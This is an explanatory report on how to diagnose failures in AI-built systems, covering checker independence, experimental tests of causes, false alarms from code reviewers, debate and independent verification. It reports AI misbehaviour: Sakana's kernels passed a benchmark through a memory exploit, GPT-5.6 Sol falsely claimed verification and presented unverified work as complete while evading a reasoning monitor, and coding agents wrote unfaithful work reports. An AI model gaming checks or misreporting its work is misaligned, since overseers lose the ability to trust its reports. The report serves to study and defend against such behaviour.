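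Within days, outsiders showed that some of the kernels were not doing the required computation. The revised paper credits a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the problem, a memory exploit that let kernels avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way this can happen in the benchmark that Sakana used. A kernel does nothing, and the test reads its "output" from memory that still contains the correct answer from an earlier calculation. Another outsider gave one of Sakana's kernels to OpenAI's o3-mini, which found a fault in it.

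Sakana apologised and said in a statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases", while the revised paper puts it at a small percentage. A follow-up by the company better shows how much such flaws can distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws.

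It is unclear which model wrote the faulty kernels, or whether o3-mini had a part in writing them. Sakana's paper lists o3-mini among the models that wrote the kernels, alongside DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), which later screened part of Sakana's published collection for cheating, attributes the whole collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These accounts therefore don't support the conclusion that another company's model found a mistake the builder's models could not. The clearest difference is that Sakana's system had asked its models for faster kernels, whereas the outsider asked o3-mini to look for a mistake.

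The builder's models came from three developers, and that variety did not protect Sakana, because every kernel went through the same faulty check.

### What to change first

A company can make its diagnostician more independent of the builder in four ways, each more demanding than the last but addressing more of the problem.

The simplest option is a fresh context, meaning a new session without the conversation in which the builder wrote the code. By itself this seems to help little. In Song's experiment, Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference well within chance, and the two kinds of review found much the same errors. When Claude was asked to review a second time in the original conversation, F1 for that pass was 21.7%, significantly lower than for a fresh review. Since a new session takes almost no effort to start, there is no good reason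 to let the builder diagnose its own failure in the old one.

The next step is to use a model from a different developer, which can add coverage if the model is strong. Song found tentative evidence that changing the model adds more than changing the instructions. Three models audited two C libraries for security problems, each from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. Two different models given the same viewpoint shared 15% of their combined findings, compared with 23% for one model given two viewpoints, though nobody checked whether the findings were real. A model from another developer also raises its own false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms in Song's main experiment came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it reported that a tool or feature did not exist.

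Ability and difference from the builder are hard to separate, so it makes sense to shortlist the most capable models first and then choose among them by how much they differ from the builder. The best test is to have each candidate look for past faults that the builder's own checks missed. The share it finds reflects both its ability and its overlap with the builder, so there is no need to estimate ρ.

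Different information can help even when the model stays the same. Examples are a statement of what the system should do, a saved batch of the pictures used in training, or the output of another tool. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, studied AI judges that IBM uses to review programs in COBOL, an old business language. The judges often failed to notice when something was missing, such as a check that a file had opened. The researchers wrote a simple program that searches for more than 30 such problems and gave its findings to the judges as hints. Working alone, four judges found about 45% to 63% of the known errors, and the best reached 74% with hints.

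That gain comes partly from the setup, since the hints named many of the errors that the judges then reported. The count also leaves out any error that both the program and the unaided judge missed. With the hints, the judges found only 45% to 70% of the problems they had reported without them, probably because the hints drew their attention elsewhere. It is safer to withhold such hints from some runs, as with an engineer's hunch.

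The most demanding change is to use a method that does not rely on a model reading and judging code, such as running the system beside a reference implementation or checking its results against a physical limit. For example, if a chip can read at most 3 terabytes a second from memory, a kernel that has to read 3 gigabytes needs at least a thousandth of a second. If the measured time is a tenth of that, the kernel cannot have read all its data, however convincing its code looks. The Stanford lab recommends checking claimed speeds against hardware limits in this way. By contrast, when Lange and colleagues asked language models to judge kernels by reading them, the models were right 73% to 82% of the time on small test sets where guessing would have scored 50%.

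No experiment has measured how much changing the diagnostic method adds compared with changing the model. Changing the method should help because measurement and code review go wrong for different reasons, so they are less likely to miss the same faults. However, the builder must not be able to interfere with the measurement. Sakana's comparison with PyTorch was a sound method, but it failed because the kernels could use the same memory as the test.

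## Testing a proposed diagnosis by experiment

A diagnosis is a claim about cause and effect, so engineers can test it by changing something and seeing what happens. The result does not depend on which model proposed the cause or how persuasive its explanation was. A diagnosis is worth testing before anyone writes a repair, because a repair agent tends to follow whatever diagnosis it receives, as happened in the small pilot by Jiang and colleagues.

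### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis accounts for every symptom and its timing | Causes that began too late or would have had other effects | Rival causes that fit the same record |
| It predicts something nobody has observed yet | Stories that fit only the known facts | Rivals that make the same prediction |
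| Engineers can use it to produce the failure on purpose | Causes that could not produce this failure | Whether a different cause produced the original failure |
| A repair removes the failure | Suspects that make no difference | Coincidence, or a repair that only hides the symptom |
| The failure returns when engineers undo the repair | Coincidence | A hidden symptom, or a second cause that must also be present |

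In the bird app, if the new loader swaps red and blue, that would explain why accuracy fell just after the rewrite and why the loss looked normal. The model should then mostly confuse birds that differ mainly in colour, and do better on birds that differ in shape. Nobody has sorted the mistakes that way yet, so this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

An engineer adds the colour swap to the old loader and retrains last week's model to reproduce the failure. If accuracy drops to about 81%, the swap alone is enough to cause the failure. The engineer then corrects the order in the new loader, retrains, and sees accuracy return to 92%. But somebody may have fixed a batch of wrong labels the same afternoon, which could also explain the recovery. To check whether the correction was responsible, the engineer puts the swap back, keeps everything else unchanged, and retrains.

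### Repairs that pass for the wrong reason

The last two tests give the strongest evidence that a change matters, but they don't show why it matters. The bird app's early stop only hides the symptom, yet it passes both tests, because accuracy falls back to 81% when the model is again trained for the usual time. The overfitting diagnosis fails the first two tests in the table, because it doesn't explain the timing of the drop and wrongly predicts how the model will do on its training pictures.

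Experiments can also identify joint causes without showing which one to change. The bird app's measured accuracy falls only when the training and test loaders differ, so changing the test loader also passes both tests, even though it leaves users with a broken app. Running all four combinations of old and new loader would show that the mismatch causes the drop, but not which loader to change.

### Two bugs that looked like one

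Engineers at OpenAI had to distinguish between competing explanations when Rockset, a database that ChatGPT uses to search for information, began to crash. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) reports that the program seemed to finish an ordinary function and then jump to an address that held no code. In some crashes, the return address, which records where to continue after a function, was empty. In others, the stack pointer, which marks the program's place in its working memory, was off by 8 bytes.

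The engineers assumed that both kinds of crash had one cause, and every hypothesis they or ChatGPT proposed had strong evidence against it. They dismissed faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They dismissed exceptions, which C++ programs use to abandon a task after an error, because some crashes happened in code that didn't use them.

After studying a few crashes in depth, the team decided to classify all of them. ChatGPT wrote a script that read part of each core dump (a snapshot of the program when it crashed), removed known false positives and sorted the crashes by type. The team ran it on every production core dump from the previous year. The shifted-pointer crashes all came from one region, had a clear start date and never occurred on machines that had been running for a long time. The team traced them to one physical computer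 that calculated incorrectly. The empty-address crashes came from many regions, and all of them happened while the program was handling an exception. Until the team separated the two types, evidence from each had counted against the true cause of the other.

The evidence that the faulty computer caused the shifted-pointer crashes is good but incomplete. Several weeks of stress tests did not reproduce the corruption, but the crashes stopped once the team took the machine out of service. Bronson does not mention putting the machine back to see whether the crashes returned, and few companies would try that on a live service.

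The other cause was an 18-year-old bug in GNU libunwind, a library that helps a program recover from an exception. The library stored the address where the program should resume, released that memory, and then read the address. If the operating system interrupted the program between the release and the read, it could overwrite the address.

That gap lasts about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which seemed far too short to explain more than a dozen crashes a day, so the engineers estimated the rate. Rockset interrupts itself about every 10⁻² seconds of processor time, so each exception has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of being interrupted in the gap. An overloaded machine can throw 10⁴ exceptions a second, so it should crash about once every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours. A few overloaded machines could produce the observed rate.

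The diagnosis also explained why an 18-year-old bug had only recently become a problem. Earlier in the year, the team had changed the code that handles each interruption. The new code used more memory, enough that it could reach the stored address. The team wrote a small program that reproduces the bug, sent it to the library's maintainers with a fix, and moved Rockset to a different library. The account doesn't give a crash count after the move.

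The crashes happened only when frequent exceptions, frequent interruptions and the extra memory use occurred together. If the engineers had reversed their recent change, the crashes would probably have stopped, and restoring it would have brought them back. The change would have looked like the root cause while the bug stayed in the library. The library is the faulty part because it broke a rule about memory and the engineers' change did not.

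ChatGPT's script made the comparison possible, and Bronson calls the resulting data set the most important step. But according to the account, the team decided to build the data set and realised that there were two bugs. ChatGPT's own hypotheses had failed, as had everyone else's. This is weak evidence about what models can do alone, because nobody gave a model the clean data and asked it to complete the diagnosis.

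### How many clean runs are enough

When a failure is intermittent, a successful run after the repair may be luck. If the fault shows in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs with the fault still present is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, n must be at least:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a fault that shows in 2% of runs, this gives 148.3, so 149 clean runs are needed.

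| Share of runs that fail | Clean runs for less than a 5% chance | Clean runs for less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The failure rate is usually itself an estimate. If engineers saw two failures in 100 runs, the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. If the true rate is at the low end, they would need more than 500 clean runs. A partial repair can also pass the test, since one that halves the rate from 2% to 1% still has a 22% chance of producing 149 clean runs.

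The chance that the fault remains after 149 clean runs also depends on how often proposed repairs work. If only one in ten of a model's proposed repairs for such faults works and the rest change nothing, that chance is about 31%, not 5%. This is because useless repairs outnumber working ones nine to one, and about 5% of the useless ones would pass all 149 runs by luck.

The runs must also take place under the conditions that caused the failure. Rockset could have passed thousands of runs on a machine that threw few exceptions, because such a machine almost never hits the gap. It therefore helps to make the failure more frequent. If it appears in half of all runs, a repair that does nothing has only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row, and undoing a repair that works should bring the failure back within a few runs.

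### A right answer without the path

A model can name the right component without tracing how it caused the symptoms. Early benchmarks could not detect this. In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on software failures. The best one, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of cases, but the benchmark did not record how each fault had spread. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that labels without this information cannot show whether a model reasoned from the evidence or got lucky with keywords.

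Its successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starts from deliberately injected faults, so the researchers could follow each fault's effects forward and record the path to the symptom. On average, 11 models correctly named at least one root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the correct identifications therefore lacked a sound explanation. The models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases.

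*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) grades agents on what they inspected as well as the cause they named. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier step uses the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents blame the exchange-rate table. One had checked the rates and the payments and followed the data between them, while the other had read only the final figure and a build log. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right cause in 68.8% of runs, and in 58.6% of runs it had also opened at least half of the items on the accepted path.

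The seven main models gave 431 correct answers, 75 of them without enough evidence. All 75 were about failures with an explicit sign, such as an error message or a failing test. The 105 correct answers about silent errors all had enough evidence, probably because a silent error has no wording to guess from. However, opening a table doesn't prove that the agent used its contents, and an agent that took a different valid route could lose credit.

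Stronger models still trace incomplete paths. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 investigations of a simulated ticket-booking service. Replacing the Qwen model in one agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the agent's accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. But in the investigations that reached the right answer, its score for the links between affected services rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 out of 1.

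Lu and colleagues also read 154 of the failed investigations to see which checks the agent had skipped. In 54% of Sonnet's failures and 68% of Qwen's, the agent had claimed a link between two services without testing it. In 26% and 52% respectively, it had not compared the incident with a period when the system was healthy. Both checks take little effort, and someone who doesn't understand the system can ask for them.

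Adding instructions to audit the investigation, along with a summary of the available data, raised accuracy in all 14 tested combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The agent with the largest gain started at 3.5% accuracy. On a set of 400 incidents, each run five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, so almost half the answers were still wrong.

### Faults reported in correct code

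A model that looks for a fault may report one that doesn't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. They asked the models whether the code met the requirement, and the models could not run any code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and a fix.

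On one of the three task sets, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and fix. Its rate of accepting faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero. Asking for an explanation alone did not always increase false rejections, but asking for both an explanation and a fix produced more of them than asking for only yes or no, for every model on every task set. A request for a diagnosis resembles the prompt that asks for both, since it asks for an explanation and often a fix, and it presupposes a fault.

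The explanations were also unreliable when the verdict was right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected faulty programs from the same task set, its explanation matched the symptom 97.5% of the time but the type of bug only 65.0% of the time.

These models are old, and newer ones don't all err in the same direction. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code that describes computer hardware. They rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, and individual models' false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, which could run their own tests, accepted wrong patches more often than they rejected correct ones. Across three models and three effort settings, they rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (8.6%) and in only 205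 of 495 reviews of wrong ones (41.4%). The wrong patches were hard to spot because all of them had passed the project's ordinary tests, and some failed stricter tests that may have demanded more than the task did.

A false-alarm rate of 8.6% sounds low, but how many reports are real depends on how common faults are:

share of reports that are real = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of items that are faulty, h is the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports, and f is the share of correct items that it wrongly reports. Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests reject 16.7% of the coding agents' patches that had passed one project's ordinary tests. The table applies their reviewers' rates to 1,000 items.

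| Share that are faulty | Real faults reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 207 | 43 | 83% |
| 16.7% | 69 | 71 | 49% |
| 2% | 8 | 84 | 9% |

Diagnosis often resembles the case in the bottom row. If one of 50 modules contains the fault and a model inspects each one, at these rates it will wrongly flag about four modules and have a 41% chance of flagging the faulty one. Evidence that narrows the search to a few modules raises the share of flagged modules that are faulty, even if the model gets no better at detecting faults.

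An unconfirmed report can still be correct. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents found at most 20.8% of the bugs that a project's maintainers had fixed, but a panel of AI judges rated most of the other problems they reported as real. The judges may make the same mistakes as the agents, so the true proportion could be lower. A real bug can also be unrelated to the failure under investigation, so a diagnosis also needs to pass the tests for cause.

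Running the code removes many false alarms. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing, they overruled the model. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on the same task set from 46.0% to 8.7%, but raised its acceptance of faulty programs from 1.9% to 3.1%. They had good tests for each task, but a company facing an unforeseen failure may not.

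A model can help write the missing tests. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), GPT-5.5 built a small test program around each of 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs, but did not make the final decision on whether each warning was real. This method removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the real bugs. Codex, which made that decision itself, removed 124 false alarms but also 18 real bugs. About 40% of the remaining warnings were real in both cases, so letting the model decide lost nearly half the real bugs without increasing their share of the remaining warnings.

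### Checks that never ran

These tests provide no evidence if the model claims to have run them but did not. In its account of internal use, OpenAI describes several such cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol's false claim to have verified an equation. It also mentions fabricated research results. The company describes the rates as low and suspects that the model's greater persistence at high effort partly causes this behavior.

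Reading the model's reasoning won't always expose a false claim. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning often described a tool failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but its final answer then presented unverified work as complete. OpenAI notes that a monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot detect this.

Unsupported claims are common in ordinary work too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In one session, an agent asked to repair a database said its change ensured the tables would exist. Its code had discarded every instruction to create them, and the user found out when the same errors came back.

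An agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked reports from agents that had built other agents. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, Sol reported a program as complete without having run its final version.

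These cases suggest what to demand with a diagnosis:

- The exact command for each check, with its time, its complete output and whether it finished normally. The software that runs the model should record these, because a model can write a convincing log of a test that never happened.
- A fingerprint of the code that ran, such as a hash (a short code that changes if the file does), to compare with the version the model delivered. This would have exposed Sol's untested final file.
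- The test script and its input data. For Sol's equation, a log alone would have shown only a script that ran and printed the right number.
- Every run, including the ones that failed or that the model abandoned. Without them, 149 clean runs could be the best stretch out of 1,000.
- A run of the same check on the broken system. A test that passes both before and after the repair says nothing about it.

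A second model can do much of the work of comparing the report with the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of ways reports go wrong. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than Astra scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But such a detector can only assess what somebody recorded, so an engineer should rerun the script for the check that the repair depends on, using a machine the diagnostician has never had access to.

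## Deciding where the checking can stop

The detector that Yang and colleagues built to find false claims in agents' reports is itself sometimes wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to trust it. A second detector would only raise the same question again. Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress, and one can state it as an argument:

1. People can trust a diagnosis only if a checker they can trust has approved it.
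2. Every checker can make mistakes.
3. People can trust a checker that can make mistakes only if another checker they can trust has checked it.
4. A chain of checkers cannot go on forever, and it cannot return to a checker that is already in it.
5. Therefore, people can never trust a diagnosis.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks some diagnoses deserve trust has to reject at least one of the first four statements. The argument applies equally to a diagnosis by a senior engineer. But when people wrote the code, the chain of checks usually ended with a colleague who knew the system, and few people asked for further checking.

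### Graders that needed grading

OpenAI encountered the problem in SEC-bench Pro, the cybersecurity test that runs an agent's flaw-triggering program on three versions of the software. The test's public grader uses the results to judge whether the flaw's cause is in the expected source files.

After using this grader for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that it could not identify causes accurately enough and replaced it with another agent. The new agent reads the record of what the first agent did, then tests whether repairing the expected files stops the program from triggering the flaw. The new agent can also be wrong, and OpenAI doesn't report how often. The change is probably still an improvement, because the verdict now rests partly on an experiment. However, a clumsy repair that disables the surrounding code would also stop the program from triggering the flaw.

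Human experts can also be the least reliable part of the check. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. They worried that an AI judge would add its own errors, so they asked for numerical answers and compared these with the experts' answers.

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the organisers showed Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, who found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in each of these cases. Its final score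 was 49 out of 50.

Astra's objections are sometimes wrong, though. Without internet access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. The correction also started from the answers that disagreed with the experts' solutions, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert shared. Such mistakes are unlikely when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions were not always independent of Astra's.

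The same thing had happened on a larger scale in older physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 152 cases from three benchmarks where the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was wrong in four. In the other 148, the question, the reference answer or the grader was at fault. For example, one grader rejected the answer P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

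A company that tests diagnostic models on its own past failures can mark a correct diagnosis wrong, because the "known" cause is only what its engineers concluded at the time. If a strong model repeatedly gives a different cause, it is worth testing both explanations before marking the model wrong.

### When checking is easier than finding

One objection to premise 3 of the regress argument is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. An engineer might need days to discover that the bird app's loader swaps red and blue, but anyone can confirm it by displaying a picture of a robin. If a check is simple enough, its mistakes may be so rare that nobody needs to check it in turn.

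In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found some support for this on programming and logic problems. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was correct. A model that approved every answer would have been right about as often as the answers were correct, so the gain from checking is roughly the difference between the two ranges.

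Even imperfect checks can quickly reduce the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis. Suppose 20% of diagnoses are wrong, and a checker approves 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, it approves 720 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the approved diagnoses are wrong. If a second checker has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, it approves 648 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so 0.3% are wrong. Each further check removes less risk than the one before, which gives people a reason to stop.

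Correlated errors weaken this reply. If the second checker approves half of the wrong diagnoses that got past the first, 10 wrong ones remain and the share is 1.5%. A third and fourth checker that miss the same errors would hardly lower that share.

Some parts of a diagnosis are also easier to check than others. Displaying an image of a robin confirms that the loader swaps colours, but not that the swap caused the whole drop in accuracy or that the system has no other faults. To rule out other faults, a checker may have to search as widely as the diagnostician did.

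### What a program run or a proof can settle

On some narrow questions, a checker can be reliable enough that premise 2 hardly matters. Running the program can show whether accuracy returns to 92% after a repair. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Its core can be small enough for experts to inspect closely, and the same core can check many proofs.

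This is most useful when a proof is too long for anyone to read. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with about 17 million lines of proof code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it, but a machine has checked every line. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to trust the proof checker and read the statement of the theorem, including its definitions, but does not have to trust Claude.

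Someone still has to read the statement carefully, because a proof establishes only what its statement specifies. For example, one could prove that the bird app's new loader always returns a picture of the right size with every colour value in range. The proof would be valid, but the robins would still be blue because the statement doesn't require the colours to be correct.

The same limit applies to program runs. In ExploitGym, another security test that OpenAI uses, a model must break into a program and retrieve a secret code that the test generates for that run. Returning the code shows that the break-in worked but not which flaw the model used, so an AI judge has to decide whether it was the intended one. Likewise, the bird app's early stop passed its test although the overfitting diagnosis was wrong.

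Tests can also fail to match their specifications. When Elasky and colleagues had models argue over answers to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the arguments exposed cases where the test checked for something other than what the written task required.

### Independent lines of evidence

Two fallible checkers can support each other, as when two witnesses who have never met describe the same car. Their agreement can be strong evidence even if each of them could be wrong. Premise 4 leaves out this kind of support because it assumes that each checker depends only on the next one in a line.

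Suppose two diagnosticians each identify the faulty module correctly half the time, independently of each other, in a system of 50 modules. If a wrong answer is equally likely to name any of the other 49 modules, both will name the same wrong module about 0.5% of the time and the right one 25% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that when both are wrong, they blame the same module 60% of the time. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer at that rate on one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied. The two would then agree on a wrong module 15% of the time, and would be right in only 62.5% of the cases where they agree. Those models were answering exam questions, and the rate for diagnosis may be lower, but the example shows that the value of agreement depends heavily on how often the two make the same mistake.

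It is safer to combine methods that go wrong for different reasons. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes how researchers built a set of 436 problems with the help of AI models without trusting any one of them. The models could propose answers and the programs that calculate them. Before admitting a problem, the researchers ran the programs, compared the results with the textbook's printed answer, checked whether models from different developers agreed, and had an expert redo the calculation. The automated checks raised too many false alarms, so the researchers never let one decide a case alone.

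#### A second compiler ends the regress

Security researchers faced a regress of this kind with compilers. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that asks users for their passwords. It also adds the code that does this to any new version of the compiler it compiles. Neither program's source code shows any sign of the additions. Recompiling the compiler doesn't remove them, because the corrupted compiler does the recompiling.

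Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered the problem with a second compiler from a different origin. The test has three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose machine code will differ from the suspect's because a different tool made it.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
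3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

The method works because two compilers that follow the same source code should produce the same output from the same input, even if their own machine code differs. The result of step 2 will be identical to the suspect if the suspect has not been tampered with, if its makers built it by compiling this source code with an earlier copy of itself, and if compiling gives the same output every time. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the result will differ from it, because the source code contains no instruction to add the trick.

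The method works only if the second compiler does not add the same trick when it compiles this source code. The second compiler can be slow, have bugs that this source code doesn't trigger, or contain a different trick aimed at other programs. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to avoid detection. Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof and tested it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one from another researcher's earlier work.

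The match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source code has a bug, both versions will have it too.

Diagnosis can borrow this idea, as engineers do when they run an AI-built system beside a reference implementation. But the condition that the two systems not share a fault is harder to meet when faults are accidental. Two unconnected programmers are unlikely to invent the same secret trick by chance, whereas Knight and Leveson's students shared misconceptions without ever discussing their work. If a company's builder assumes a particular order of colours, the company needs a second loader from a person or system that doesn't make the same assumption.

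### Measuring how often a checker misses faults

Another objection to premise 3 is that a company does not need a second opinion on every verdict if it knows how often its checker is wrong. Measuring that error rate requires cases where the right answer is certain. The recorded causes of past failures may be wrong, as recorded answers to the physics problems were. But an engineer who plants a fault in a copy of the system already knows where it is.

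Suppose the engineer plants 60 faults and the checker finds them all. As with clean runs after a repair, setting the chance of this result, (1 − m)⁶⁰, equal to 5% gives a limit on the true miss rate m:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The checker's miss rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A single miss would have raised that limit to about 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the checker would have to find 299 planted faults without a miss. The test should also include sound code or correct diagnoses, since a checker that rejects everything will never miss a fault.

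The 5% applies only to faults like those planted. Suppose the checker really misses 2% of such faults, but 80% of another kind that nobody thought to plant. If that kind makes up a tenth of real faults, the checker misses almost 10% overall. In an AI-built system, the unplanted kind may make up a larger share, because the builder's own tests have already removed many ordinary faults.

An AI model can easily plant hundreds of faults, but only of the kinds it can generate, and a checker with similar training will probably check for the same kinds. Planted faults make a better test when they are modeled on failures that got past every check and were discovered some other way, such as through a user's complaint. Mixing the planted cases with ordinary work also helps, because the checker then cannot distinguish a test from real work.

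#### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two checkers can also provide an estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose one finds 30 faults in a system, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Together, they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. Since the first checker found 18 of the 24 faults that the second found, or 75%, it has presumably found about 75% of all the faults. Its 30 faults are then 75% of the total:

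estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

That leaves about four unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to about 45, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the second checker is no more likely to find a fault the first one found than one it missed. This assumption fails when the checkers share blind spots. If the system contains another 20 faults that neither checker can detect, the counts of 30, 24 and 18 and the estimate stay the same, but 24 faults remain unfound instead of four.

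In Song's experiment, which used 150 planted errors, one Claude review found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of about 102 errors, which implies that 17 remained unfound, but the actual number was 65.

The estimate can also be too high. If one checker concentrates on data loading and the other on numerical code, they will share few findings even if each is thorough. For AI checkers that read the same code, however, an estimate that is too low is the greater danger. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, keep looking when it is high, and not take a low one as a good reason to stop.

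### Two models before a weaker judge

In AI safety research, debate means that two models argue about an answer in front of a judge who may be less capable than either. If one model makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. Supporters of debate also reject premise 3 because they think people can trust a fallible judge if the opposing arguments prevent mistakes the judge would otherwise make.

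Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, argued for or against it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process without a critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

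| Task | Arguing model | Judge | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

On code, debate clearly helped only one of the three pairings, and that gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it was mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers.

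Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that gained and those that did not. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims itself. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge and made the judge less careful. The judge had worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can test a pairing for both traits on cases with known answers before relying on its debates.

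Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For a diagnosis, it is therefore probably enough to ask a strong critic for one set of objections and have the judge test each of them. The critic should preferably be a different model from the diagnostician, because two copies of the same model may miss the same faults.

People may benefit from debate more consistently than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when only one model argued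 its case. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

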